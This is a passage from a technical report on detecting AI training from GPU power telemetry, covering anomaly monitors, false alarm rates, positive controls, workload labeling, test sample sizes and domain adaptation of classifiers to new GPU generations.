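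On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of idle windows and 0.6% of decode windows (2 of 340). Both decode errors were in the first window of a run, so they came from the job starting up. Kimpson's own classifier, which had learned from examples of training as well, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the same decode windows.

The isolation forest also flagged every window of ordinary training in his development data. But it flagged non-AI work almost as consistently, and the scores of the two overlapped. An alarm from this method means that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare, and an inspector would still have to find out whether it was training or something else, which could be a physics simulation.

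In continuous use, Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It raised no false alarms in 29 minutes of decode and one in 8.35 hours of idle. Both tests were short, and the true rate during decode could be as high as six false alarms an hour. One false alarm per 8.35 hours would mean about 1,200 an hour across 10,000 idle GPUs.

### An incomplete recording

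The recording has to include every permitted job. When Kimpson left prefill out, the isolation forest flagged 100% of prefill windows. With prefill included, it flagged 1 of 170 windows, but these came from the run it had learned from. Leaving out a job is at least easy to notice, because the monitor raises alarms whenever that job runs.

Kimpson's recordings covered one small model and took about an hour and a half. A commercial service would need far more. For an operator serving 20 models, recording prefill and decode at three levels of demand would mean 120 jobs. At 14 minutes each, that is 28 hours of GPU time, and inspectors would have to record again whenever the operator added a model or updated its software. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list of jobs. More variety in the permitted work would make it harder to distinguish from other work, and the scores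 already overlapped. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI windows between 0.66 and 0.71.

### Drift between days

A recording from one day may not match the same job on another. Kimpson tested this with a very short reference recording of ten windows, taken over about four minutes of a decode run, and repeated the test with runs from three different days. On average, the test flagged 11% of the rest of the reference's own run as not matching, compared with 29% of decode from the other days.

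The small sample accounts for the 11% error, so the change of day accounts for at most the other 18 percentage points. Some of those may come from changes in procedure. For two runs that followed the same protocol two days apart, the figure was 22% in each direction.

What drifted is unclear. The GPU's speed probably didn't, since Ujeniya and colleagues saw less than 1% variation on individual chips over many months, and Sinha and colleagues found about the same spread across Summit on every day of the week. But both groups ran fixed programs at full load and measured only speed. Kimpson's features describe fine detail in the current, and that detail could change with temperature or small changes in software timing.

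Recording over several days largely solved the problem for decode. The main version of the isolation forest used recordings from several sessions and flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows across four days, all at the start of a run. Its results for idle were less consistent, with 0.1% of windows flagged one day and 9% the next. False ripple may be the cause, since it can be much stronger than the real signal when the GPU is idle.

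### Checking that the monitor still responds

A monitor that raises no false alarms may also miss nearly all the work it should flag. Kimpson produced such a monitor through a mistake that an honest inspector could make. He trained an isolation forest on decode alone but set its threshold using both decode and idle. The forest scored idle as very unusual, so including it raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then raised no alarms on permitted work, but it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows.

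An inspector can detect this kind of failure with a positive control, by running a job known to be training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of training windows and the broken one flagged almost none, so one control run would have distinguished them.

Controls should cover several kinds of training, including those most similar to the permitted work, because a monitor can miss one kind and still flag another. Kimpson simulated a fine-tuning run getting into the recordings of permitted work by mistake, adding 50 windows of training to the 680 permitted ones. The isolation forest then missed every window of a new full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window of LoRA training. An inspector who used only LoRA as a control would have concluded that the monitor was working.

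Positive controls, here known training jobs, are just as useful for an ordinary classifier on a new cluster. They measure how much training the classifier misses, and known inference jobs measure how often it raises false alarms. Running both kinds of job requires much less access than recording every permitted job, but someone still has to run them on the target system.

### Choosing between the routes

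A verifier could use either a classifier built elsewhere or recordings from the monitored chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses physical signatures of known workloads. Kimpson describes the paper's proposal as a hybrid in which the verifier records the permitted jobs on its own chips.

| | Classifier built elsewhere | Recordings from the monitored chips | Recordings from the verifier's chips |
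|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Training, inference and other work | Every permitted job | Every permitted job |
| Access needed | Telemetry only | Telemetry and temporary access to the operator's chips and code | Telemetry and copies of the operator's jobs |
| What must stay the same | The difference between training and other work, across chips, sites and jobs | Each job's telemetry from day to day | Each job's telemetry across chips, sites and days |
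| Meaning of an alarm | The job looks like training | The job is not on the list | The job is not on the list |
| A new, permitted kind of inference | May get the right label | Raises an alarm until recorded | Raises an alarm until recorded |

A classifier built elsewhere is the only one of the three that could work at a site that provides only telemetry, but its errors on a new job are unpredictable, as the prefill results show. Using recordings from the monitored chips avoids transfer between GPU models, but requires a cooperative operator, a complete list of jobs and repeated visits. A cluster operator monitoring its own machines already has that access, so it mainly has to keep the recordings up to date.

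In a large cluster, recording on the monitored chips may not avoid transfer entirely. Kimpson recorded and monitored a single GPU. Inspectors at a site with 10,000 GPUs would probably record a sample and apply the resulting classifier to the rest, so it would have to tolerate differences between chips of the same model. Features that ignore the size of the signal would remove some of those differences, but not an 8% difference in step time. Each GPU would also need its own sensor. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data center, whereas measuring each chip precisely might require thousands of devices and changes to the servers.

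The hybrid keeps inspectors out of the operator's data center, but the operator has to hand over its jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to analyze sensitive material while keeping it confidential, such as using a small computing cluster that both sides can physically secure. The verifier would also need GPUs, software, cooling and a network similar enough to the operator's to produce matching signatures.

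No one appears to have tested the hybrid. A first experiment would need only two GPUs of the same model in different servers. A researcher would record permitted jobs on one, monitor the same jobs on the other, and compare the false alarm rate with Kimpson's 0.6% for decode on a single GPU. Repeating this with more pairs would also show how many GPUs inspectors need to sample in a large cluster.

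## What labels would a new system need?

An operator needs labeled examples from a new cluster, whether to retrain a classifier or to test an existing one. The V100 benchmark's labels are a poor starting point because most jobs on a current cluster fit none of its 26 classes. Labels that describe what a job does, such as training or inference, stay useful longer than labels that name a neural network.

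### What the old class list leaves out

The MIT benchmark contains no inference workloads, although Samsi and colleagues planned to add them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, none of which are on the MIT list. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the list has nothing similar.

Many jobs on university clusters don't involve neural networks. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) analyzed 7,399 jobs on one such cluster over ten days. Users in chemistry and in chemical and biological engineering reserved 61% of the GPU time, and users in computer science reserved 5%. Cankur's *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* found that 44% of jobs on Perlmutter did their arithmetic only in FP64, a 64-bit format common in simulations and rare in neural networks. A company's cluster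 can be just as specialized. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster whose single tenant develops language models. Its largest jobs mainly continued the pretraining of existing models.

### Two levels of label

Broad labels can be defined without naming a network, chip or framework, so the definitions will still apply to networks that don't exist yet. Training changes a model's weights, while inference runs a model without changing them. Non-AI work runs no model, and an inactive GPU does almost nothing.

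A new dataset could store a broad label, a narrower activity, and the network's name as a description:

| Example | Broad label | Activity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from the MIT list | Training | Full training | Image network, TensorFlow, V100 |
| Llama with LoRA | Training | Adapter training | Language model, BF16, H100 |
| Qwen3 answering requests | Inference | Prefill or decode | Language model, FP8, H200 |
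| Molecular simulation | Non-AI | Simulation | FP64, A100 |
| Server waiting for a request | Inactive | Model loaded | Language model, H200 |

Labels can be mapped from network to job type, but not back. Every ResNet-50 job on the MIT list is a training job, but the label "training" doesn't identify the network.

Mapping old labels to broad ones makes it possible to combine datasets. But if someone added the MIT recordings to Rahman and Tajdari's data, every V100 window would be labeled "training", and a classifier could learn to label anything from a V100 as training. To prevent this, the combined dataset would also need inference and non-AI work from V100s.

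The network's name is still worth recording. Testers need it to keep all versions of a network out of the training data, and it helps them find which jobs a classifier gets wrong.

### Fine-tuning and evaluation

Fine-tuning changes weights, so it counts as training under the broad definition. A rule about large pretraining runs might exempt it, but telemetry is little help in telling the two apart, because full fine-tuning repeats the same cycle as pretraining. The main difference is whether the weights started out random or came from an existing model, and labelers have to get that information from records.

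Different kinds of fine-tuning are easier to tell apart. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation as separate configurations. Gradient accumulation adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, so updates are further apart.

Many training jobs also pause to evaluate the model on examples kept out of training. Evaluation uses only forward passes, so the GPU is running inference during these pauses, even though the job is a training job. A job that evaluates for two minutes every hour spends about 3% of its time this way. If the evaluation runs on a separate GPU, though, that GPU runs only inference.

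### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to label because generating text is a large part of the job. As *ReFlow* (2026) describes, a language model generates many responses, software scores them, and a training stage uses the scores to update the weights. The telemetry depends on how the system divides these stages among GPUs. *CTRL* (2026) distinguishes three layouts:

- **Taking turns.** Every GPU switches between generation and training. Some also wait for the slowest response to finish. *TIDE* (2026) measured idle time of up to 30% of the total run time in this layout.
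- **Separate pools.** Some GPUs generate and others train. In the simplest version, the training pool sits idle until all the responses are ready, according to *RolloutPipe* (2026). Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DynaResize*, go further and move GPUs from one pool to the other during a job.
- **Sharing.** Each GPU generates and trains at the same time, so one power reading covers both.

Suppose a job uses six GPUs for generation and two for training. The job as a whole is training, but the six generating GPUs never update the model's weights. If a dataset labeled all eight GPUs "training", a classifier that correctly recognized what each GPU was doing would score 25% accuracy.

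Inference jobs can also be split across GPUs. Wang and colleagues ran some tests with prefill and decode on separate H200s. Both GPUs have the same broad label, inference, but different activity labels.

### Window, GPU or job

A classifier receives a window of telemetry from one GPU, so its training label should describe what that GPU did during that window. The dataset should store the job's overall purpose separately.

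Copying the job's label to every window would mislabel windows in which the GPU was idle, and these are common even in long jobs. Lei and colleagues examined jobs that ran for at least two hours on a university AI cluster. For 24% of the GPU time assigned to these jobs, no program was loaded on the GPU, and for another 15% a program was loaded but did almost nothing. About 39% of windows would therefore be labeled with an activity that wasn't happening.

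Work can also be spread unevenly across a job's GPUs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* measures this with a spatial imbalance score:

imbalance = 1 − (total activity of all GPUs) / (number of GPUs × activity of the busiest GPU)

The imbalance score is 0 if all the GPUs are equally busy and 0.75 if only one of four is working. Among Perlmutter jobs with a score above 0.5, Cankur found that about half left three-quarters of their GPUs underused, mostly by reserving four and using one. A high score is an easy way to tell that one label won't fit every GPU in the job.

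Window labels need a precise rule. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step (the weight update), and excludes windows with a partial one from his detection rates. The share of windows that count as training therefore depends on window length. In the Meta training run described earlier, the median training step took 19.3 seconds. If the weight update took half a second of that, 23% of five-second windows would contain a complete update, 5% would contain part of one, and 72% would contain none. Most of those 72% would show forward and backward passes but would not count as training. A 30-second window would always contain a complete update.

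Recording when each phase starts and ends is safer, because labels can then be worked out for any window length. Wang and colleagues make this possible by including timestamped events with their recordings. Windows should also not run from one job into the next. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) starts a new segment of telemetry whenever the set of jobs on a server changes or there is a gap of more than two minutes.

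Labeling a job from its windows requires another rule. Calling a job "training" if any window looks like training would mislabel long inference jobs. An hour of inference on eight GPUs produces 960 windows of 30 seconds, so a 1% false alarm rate would mislabel about ten of them. Requiring at least 10% of the windows on any one GPU (12 of 120) to look like training would tolerate those errors unless they were concentrated on one GPU. This rule would also label the reinforcement learning job with two training GPUs as training, provided those GPUs were training at least 10% of the time.

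### Labels from known jobs

Running known jobs gives the most reliable labels, because the person who starts the job knows what it does and can record when each phase begins. It also uses no user data, but it takes GPU time, and someone has to write and test the scripts.

Staff scripts may not resemble users' jobs. In Wang and colleagues' main collection, for example, every model is fine-tuned on the same set of instructions with the same preprocessing. The labels are correct, but training on these runs exposes a classifier to little of the variety in data loading found on a shared cluster.

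### Labels from scheduler records and scripts

Most clusters already keep a record of every job. On Perlmutter, the telemetry has no job numbers, so researchers match each reading to a job by server and time. The scheduler's record then gives the job's size, duration and submission command, but not a description of the work.

Cankur labeled jobs from 2023 as machine learning if the submission command contained any of 18 keywords. He warns that this misses jobs whose commands lack the keywords and includes some that contain them by coincidence. The list includes both "training" and "inference", so the label doesn't separate the two. Keyword lists also go out of date, much as class lists do. This one includes "cnn", "lstm" and "bert" but no current language model, so a command that serves Llama through vLLM could match none of the keywords.

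Lei and colleagues used keywords to sort the jobs on their cluster into training, batch inference, serving and other. They describe the labels as suitable only for coarse grouping. They could confirm 1,725 of 11,791 long jobs as serving. In *OmniPilot* (2026), only 903 of 500,000 jobs on a cluster with A100s and H100s were recognizable as vLLM or something similar. The records didn't include the model or precision, and the researchers chose not to search job scripts, to protect users' privacy.

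Filtering by job status can also distort the sample. In *SAKURAONE*, canceled jobs account for 73.5% of the GPU time, so keeping only jobs marked "completed" would discard most of the cluster's work.

Programs provide better evidence than job names. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) point out that users can give a program any name and that many unrelated programs are called "a.out", a compiler's default. For Python jobs, the program's name is just the Python interpreter's. Instead of relying on names, they computed fuzzy hashes of the programs, short codes that change only slightly when a file changes slightly. On LUMI, a European supercomputer, the hashes matched an unnamed program to a known climate model without anyone reading the file's contents.

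For Python jobs, their software lists the packages a script imports. Importing PyTorch suggests AI work but doesn't distinguish training from inference. The software also misses jobs in containers, which many AI users rely on.

Code and logs would be enough to label most jobs. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a trace of 500 training jobs from a 1,024-GPU cluster that includes the code, logs and hardware readings. Logs often give the time of each training step, so they would also provide window labels. But few operators could share such records, and an outside verifier would usually be monitoring telemetry to avoid reading them.

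To protect privacy, MIT left job names and working directories out of the scheduler fields it released, so outsiders can't apply keyword rules to the unlabeled jobs.

### Declarations and clustering

An operator could ask users to choose "training", "inference" or "other" when they submit a job. This takes almost no effort and can record a job's purpose, which telemetry can't. However, users may choose carelessly or reuse an old script with the wrong entry. A verifier would also need independent confirmation, because the user's declaration is the claim being tested.

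Few users may join a voluntary scheme. LUMI has about 200 active users a month, and 12 took part in the three-month trial by Jakobsche and colleagues. Lei and colleagues instead collected data by default, let users opt out and anonymized the results.

The remaining approach is to group similar telemetry automatically and have a person name each group. Lei and colleagues did this with up to ten seconds of readings from just before a GPU became inactive. In one group, with 48% of the cases, there was heavy traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Another 33% went straight from computation to inactivity, a pattern the researchers say fits both serving and training. The groups were useful for finding causes of idle time, but they would not work as labels for a training detector.

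Clustering can also split the same application across several groups, a problem that *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) notes in earlier work. Testing a classifier against labels that come from telemetry alone is circular, because the classifier could score 99% by reproducing the grouping even if half the groups mixed training with inference. Clustering is better for choosing which jobs a person should look at.

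| Source | Main cost | Main error | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jobs | GPU time and scripts | Jobs differ from those of real users | No user data |
| Scheduler records | Writing and checking rules | Names are missing or misleading | Reveals job names and users |
| Scripts, code and logs | Access and staff time | Few errors, but some logs are incomplete | Reveals users' work |
| User declarations | One extra field | Careless or outdated answers | Reveals only the answer |
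| Clustering and inspection | Looking at each group | Groups mix different activities | Telemetry only, unless someone inspects the jobs |

Known jobs are the best source for training a classifier because they can supply labels for individual windows. A random sample of users' jobs is better for testing, with the users' declarations checked against code or logs where users allow it.

The test labels have to be more accurate than the classifier is claimed to be. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 95%. With two classes, and label errors unrelated to the classifier's errors, a classifier that is 97% accurate would score about 92%.

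### A budget of 600 runs

Suppose an operator records 20 workloads at three batch sizes and two precisions, with five repeats of five minutes each. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 600 runs, which take 50 hours. If each run occupies a whole eight-GPU server, the total for just one GPU model is 400 GPU-hours, more than three times the 117 GPU-hours in Rahman and Tajdari's dataset.

Loading a large model could take two of the five minutes. Recording five full minutes of activity after loading would then add 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. If every workload fits on one GPU, the operator could run eight at once, which would reduce the original total to 50 GPU-hours. But the jobs would compete for the same processors and storage, which could change their telemetry.

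The 600 runs could also cover 100 workloads with one repeat each instead of five. Some repeats are worth keeping because they show how much the telemetry varies between days and GPUs, but a fifth repeat of the same script adds much less variety than a new script.

### How many jobs a test needs

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is *p* and a tester checks it on *n* independent jobs. The chance that it makes no errors is *pⁿ*. To claim an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough jobs that a classifier with exactly 95% accuracy would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

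0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 jobs. For a claim of 99% accuracy, the same calculation gives 298.1, or 299 jobs. If the classifier makes errors, the tester needs more:

| Errors in the test | Jobs needed to claim 95% | Jobs needed to claim 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. Adding jobs after each error until the result passes would make the claim too generous.

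A small test will also reject many good classifiers. One with a true accuracy of 97% has only a 17% chance of getting all 59 jobs right. The 124-job test needs about twice as many labeled jobs but allows two errors.

These numbers are for a single accuracy figure. To show that the classifier misses at most 5% of training jobs and falsely flags at most 5% of other jobs, the tester needs 59 jobs of each kind, and the classifier must get them all right. Separate claims about LoRA or reinforcement learning would each need 59 jobs of that type.

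### Why windows from one job do not count separately

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if an error on one example doesn't make an error on another more likely. Windows from one job share code, batch size, chip and cooling, so if the classifier mistakes one for training, it will probably mistake the rest for training too.

If every window in a job gets the same result, a test on six jobs with ten windows each has only six independent examples. Six correct answers support a claim of 61% accuracy, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05, whereas 60 independent correct answers would be enough for the 95% claim.

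Real windows may be less closely related than that. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of windows, *m* is the number per job, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same job. Rahman and Tajdari's pooled test had 26,496 windows, about 19 per run. If *ρ* were 0.8, those windows would be worth about 1,700 independent ones.

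Repeated runs of one script have the same problem. In the budget above, the 600 runs come from only 20 workloads. If the classifier got either all or none of each workload's runs right, 600 correct answers would support a claim of only 86% accuracy on new workloads. Spreading the 600 runs over 100 workloads would raise that to 97%. Either claim would cover only workloads like those the operator chose.

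Even a random sample of users' jobs can contain many near-copies. In the LUMI trial, one person submitted 11,782 of the 13,448 jobs. A random sample of 59 would include about 52 from that person, so the tester should limit how many jobs come from each user and script.

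## How can a classifier be retrained with few new labels?

An operator can adapt a classifier built on old GPUs to new ones instead of discarding it. Some methods need only unlabeled telemetry from the new system, others need a few dozen labels, and the rest need hundreds or thousands. *INSIGHT-HPC*, which concerns faults on supercomputers, notes that labeled examples are hard to maintain because new hardware and workloads bring new patterns. No one appears to have tested these methods on moving a GPU workload classifier to a new GPU generation, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

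### Rescaling the readings

The simplest correction assumes that each reading on the new system is a straight-line function of the old one:

target reading = *a* × source reading + *b*

The idle and heavy-calculation recordings described earlier are enough to calculate *a* and *b* for power. Dividing by the power limit is the special case in which *b* is zero.

*Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (Jamshidi, Siegmund and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on four programs, including a video encoder and a database, by comparing their performance before and after 36 changes of hardware, workload or software version. After small changes, a linear formula often converted the old predictions into good new ones. After severe changes, only some knowledge carried over, such as which settings affected performance. The equivalent for a workload classifier would be to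 keep the list of useful features but learn new cutoffs. This evidence is indirect because the study used regression (predicting a number), not classification.

Rescaling fails when different jobs need different corrections, such as one that waits for data on the new chip and one that doesn't.

### Matching means and covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, also adjusts how the features vary together. It transforms the labeled source examples to resemble the target telemetry, then trains a new classifier on them with their original labels. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) introduced the method, and *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) describes the practical version:

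*X*′ = *X* (*C*_S + *γI*)^(−1/2) (*C*_T + *γI*)^(1/2)

Here *X* holds the source features, one row per window, and *C*_S and *C*_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. The first factor "whitens" the source data, which removes the correlations between features and gives each the same variance. The second gives the features the target's variances and correlations. *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* is a small constant that ensures the first matrix has an inverse. To also match the means, a designer subtracts the source average beforehand and adds the target average afterward.

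With a single feature, CORAL amounts to the per-GPU standardization described earlier. If power averages 180 watts with a standard deviation of 60 on the V100s, and 420 watts with a standard deviation of 140 on the H100s, CORAL converts a V100 reading of 240 watts to 560 watts. With several features, it can also correct for changes in how they correlate, such as the weaker correlation between power and utilization when the H100's sensor averages power over one second.

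CORAL assumes that one transformation suits every kind of job. Like per-GPU standardization, it is vulnerable to label shift. If the new cluster runs mostly inference, CORAL would squeeze the old training examples into the range of the new inference jobs. It also needs plenty of unlabeled telemetry. With Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features, each covariance matrix has 13,861 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred windows.

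### Weighting the source examples

Another approach leaves the source examples unchanged but gives more weight to those that resemble the target telemetry. Suppose two clusters have the same GPU model, but the old one mostly ran large batches and the new one mostly runs small ones. The old cluster's few small-batch examples are then the most relevant. The weight of an example with features *x* is:

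*w*(*x*) = p_target(*x*) / p_source(*x*)

If a pattern of readings makes up 2% of the source windows and 10% of the target windows, each source window with that pattern gets a weight of 5. An error on one of these windows then adds as much to the training loss as the same error on five windows with a weight of 1.

Estimating these frequencies directly is impractical with many features. Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022), in *ADATIME*, instead train a second classifier to distinguish source examples from target examples. If *r*(*x*) is its estimated probability that an example came from the source, and there are *N*_S source and *N*_T target examples, then:

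*w*(*x*) = (*N*_S / *N*_T) × (1 − *r*(*x*)) / *r*(*x*)

With equal numbers of each, a source window that looks 80% likely to have come from the target gets a weight of 4.

Weighting the source examples assumes covariate shift, so the same readings must imply the same label on both systems. The source must also include examples of any readings that are common on the target. V100 recordings contain no readings near 600 watts, so no weighting of them can represent an H100 running at that power.

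Even with some overlap, a few examples can dominate the training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source windows have a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 0.1. A standard estimate of the effective number of examples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 12, so the classifier would in effect learn from a dozen windows, perhaps all from one job.

### Correcting for a different mix of jobs

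Label shift has its own correction, and it requires no retraining. Take a detector that catches 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others, close to Rahman and Tajdari's pooled results. As in the earlier example of a chatbot cluster, its precision (the share of flagged windows that really are training) falls as training becomes rarer:

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per 100,000 windows | False flags | Precision |
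|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 5% | 4,945 | 2,907 | 63% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |

The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a class's probability is proportional to its share times how often the class produces the observed readings, and label shift changes only the share.

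Suppose training made up half the source windows but makes up only 5% of the target's, and the detector gives a window an 80% probability of being training. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its target share to its source share gives 0.8 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.08 for training and 0.2 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.38 for everything else. Dividing by the sum of the two gives a corrected training probability of 0.08/0.46, or about 17%. The original output would have to exceed 95% for training to remain the more likely label.

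The correction makes the probabilities more realistic but doesn't help the detector separate the classes. With two classes, it has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more training workloads.

An operator can estimate the new share of training windows, *s*, without labels if the recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. The detector flags a fraction 0.989*s* + 0.0306(1 − *s*) of all windows, so if it flags 7.85%, *s* is 5%. But if a new chip has also raised the false-positive rate to 10%, the detector would flag 14.4% of windows at the same 5% share, and the equation would give 12%. The correction would then use the wrong mix as well as the wrong error rates.

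### How much adaptation helps without labels

Ragab and colleagues compared 11 adaptation methods on recordings from body sensors, brain electrodes and machinery. Most of these methods train a neural network to compute features whose distribution is similar on source and target data. The study treated each person as a separate system in the activity and sleep data, and each of four operating conditions as a separate system in the machine-fault data.

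The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 100. No target labels were used to adapt the networks or choose their settings.

| Data | No adaptation | Worst of 11 methods | Average | Best of 11 methods | Trained on labeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (UCIHAR) | 66 | 78 | 85 | 90 | 100 |
| Activity (WISDM) | 49 | 41 | 53 | 60 | 98 |
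| Activity (HHAR) | 63 | 65 | 72 | 79 | 99 |
| Sleep stages | 52 | 56 | 60 | 61 | 72 |
| Machine faults | 73 | 53 | 78 | 91 | 99 |

Adaptation usually helped, but it rarely closed most of the gap with a classifier trained on the target. On two datasets, the worst method hurt more than it helped. Someone without target labels couldn't tell which method was best or whether a given method had made the classifier worse.

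A few labels can help in choosing a method's settings, but not always reliably. The score of 53 on machine faults came from a method called DSAN, with settings chosen by their performance on source data. When Ragab and colleagues instead chose the settings using five labeled target examples per class, 15 in all, the score rose to 75. The same procedure lowered the score of another method, CDAN, from 72 to 65.

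These are classification tasks, like workload identification, but the shifts may be quite different. For example, the differences between two people walking are not the same kind as those between a V100 and an H100 training the same network.

### The error that unlabeled data can't reveal

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, helps explain why adaptation without labels can fail. For two-class problems, and leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, it states:

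target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + *λ*

The distance *d* compares the unlabeled source and target data. Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree on some fraction of the source data and some fraction of the target data. *d* is twice the largest difference between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of classifiers. It requires no labels because disagreement depends only on the classifiers' outputs.

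The last term, *λ*, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, which is the classifier of the chosen type that makes this sum smallest. If *λ* is large, no single classifier of this type works well on both systems.

The earlier cutoff in watts shows how this happens. Training jobs drew 210 to 285 watts on the V100 and 455 to 665 on the H100, while inference jobs drew 90 to 165 and 210 to 420. Suppose the classifier uses only a cutoff in watts, half the windows on each chip are training, and the readings are spread evenly over each range. A cutoff of 188 watts makes no errors on the V100 but mislabels all H100 inference, for an error of 50% there. A cutoff of 430 makes no errors on the H100 but mislabels all V100 training, again for an error of 50%. No cutoff brings the sum of the two chips' errors below 50%, so *λ* is 0.5. If power is expressed as a fraction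 of each chip's power limit, the cutoff of 0.625 makes no errors on either chip and *λ* is zero.

Unlabeled H100 telemetry would show one group of windows below 420 watts and another above 455, but not whether the lower group was inference, small-batch training or a mixture. Two clusters that differed only in what the lower group was would have the same *d* and the same source error, but *λ* could be zero for one and large for the other. Calculating *λ* requires the joint classifier's target error, which can't be measured without target labels.

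A method that makes source and target telemetry look alike reduces *d*, but it can raise *λ* by matching the wrong groups. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on target error, and that limit can be uninformative. When two systems' telemetry is easy to tell apart, *d* can approach its maximum of 2, where the limit is at least 100%.

### Fine-tuning with a few dozen samples

A designer who has some labeled examples from the new hardware or cluster can fine-tune the existing classifier. In a neural network, the early layers compute general features and the last layer turns them into an answer. The designer often replaces the last layer and continues training on the new examples, assuming the features are still useful.

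Prashanthi, Taluri and colleagues (2024), in *PowerTrain*, used this method to predict the power draw and step time of training jobs on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with built-in GPUs. The inputs were the number of active CPU cores and the clock speeds of the CPU, GPU and memory. They first trained networks on 4,368 combinations of these settings for one job, ResNet-18 on the Orin AGX board. For each new job or board, they then replaced each network's last layer and fine-tuned the network on 50 combinations.

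On an older board, whose GPU uses the V100's Volta architecture instead of Ampere, the fine-tuned networks had average errors of 11% for power and 12% for step time on the same job. Networks trained from scratch on the same 50 samples had errors of 18% and 21%. When both the board and the job were new, the fine-tuned networks' errors were 9% and 14%.

Fine-tuning helped most when there was very little data. For YOLO, an object-detection network, the power error with 10 samples was 6.8% with fine-tuning and 21% without it. With 50 or more samples, the two approaches were about equally accurate for YOLO.

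The starting job also affected accuracy. Networks first trained on ResNet predicted MobileNet's power with an error of 5.6%, compared with 9.7% for networks first trained on YOLO. Prashanthi and colleagues suggest that ResNet worked best because its power varied most across the settings. By the same reasoning, a source dataset for workload classification should cover a wide range of power levels and batch sizes.

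*PowerTrain* is only indirect evidence about workload classification, because it predicts watts, which is a regression task. Its 50 samples were also much easier to collect than 50 workload labels would be. The board's own sensor provided the correct value for each sample, and all 50 came from one job, so collection took less than 25 minutes. Fifty windows from one labeled job would do little to improve a workload classifier's accuracy on other jobs. Fine-tuning on such a narrow set can even reduce its accuracy on job types that the set leaves out.

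A random forest has no last layer to replace. One option is to keep each tree's splits and use target data to recalculate the labels at the ends of the branches. This fails when the old cutoffs no longer separate the classes, as with the 188-watt cutoff on the H100. The forest then needs new trees with new cutoffs.

### Choosing which jobs to label

Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which examples to label. The classifier runs on a pool of unlabeled examples, and software selects those with the least confident predictions. A person labels them, and the classifier is retrained. This cycle repeats until the label limit is reached or accuracy is high enough.

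Aksar, Sencan and colleagues (2022), in *ALBADross*, compared three measures of doubt:

- Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest class.
- Margin is the gap between the two likeliest classes, and a small gap means more doubt.
- Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all the classes, and is highest when they are equally likely.

Uncertainty, margin and entropy sampling all choose the same example when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a classifier gives one window probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for training, inference and other work, and gives another 0.61, 0.39 and 0. Uncertainty and entropy sampling would choose the first window, and margin sampling would choose the second.

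Aksar and colleagues used the method to diagnose faults, such as memory leaks, from supercomputer telemetry. They created the faults deliberately, so they knew the correct labels. On a testbed of Intel processors, a random forest trained on 55 labeled examples, one for each combination of application and condition, had an F1 score of 0.86 (out of 1). Another 21 labels chosen by uncertainty raised the score to 0.95, while random selection needed about 600 to reach it. On a larger production system, the method needed 200 labels beyond the initial 30 to reach 0.95.

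They also tested applications missing from the initial training data, which is closer to the problem of classifying new jobs. When that data covered two of 11 applications, the average F1 score was about 0.7, and the classifier raised false alarms on 35% of healthy examples. Labeling about 50 chosen examples raised the score to 0.95. However, they did not test the classifier on a different machine from the one it was trained on.

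Kelleher, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning and Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection in Time-Series Data*, did test a change of system. They used six collections of time series, mostly measurements from online services, in which the task was to find abnormal points. For each target, they merged the other five collections, transformed them with CORAL, trained a random forest, and then added target labels chosen by uncertainty. The table shows F1 scores for five of the targets:

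| Target | No target labels | 80 labels | 1,280 labels | Trained only on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
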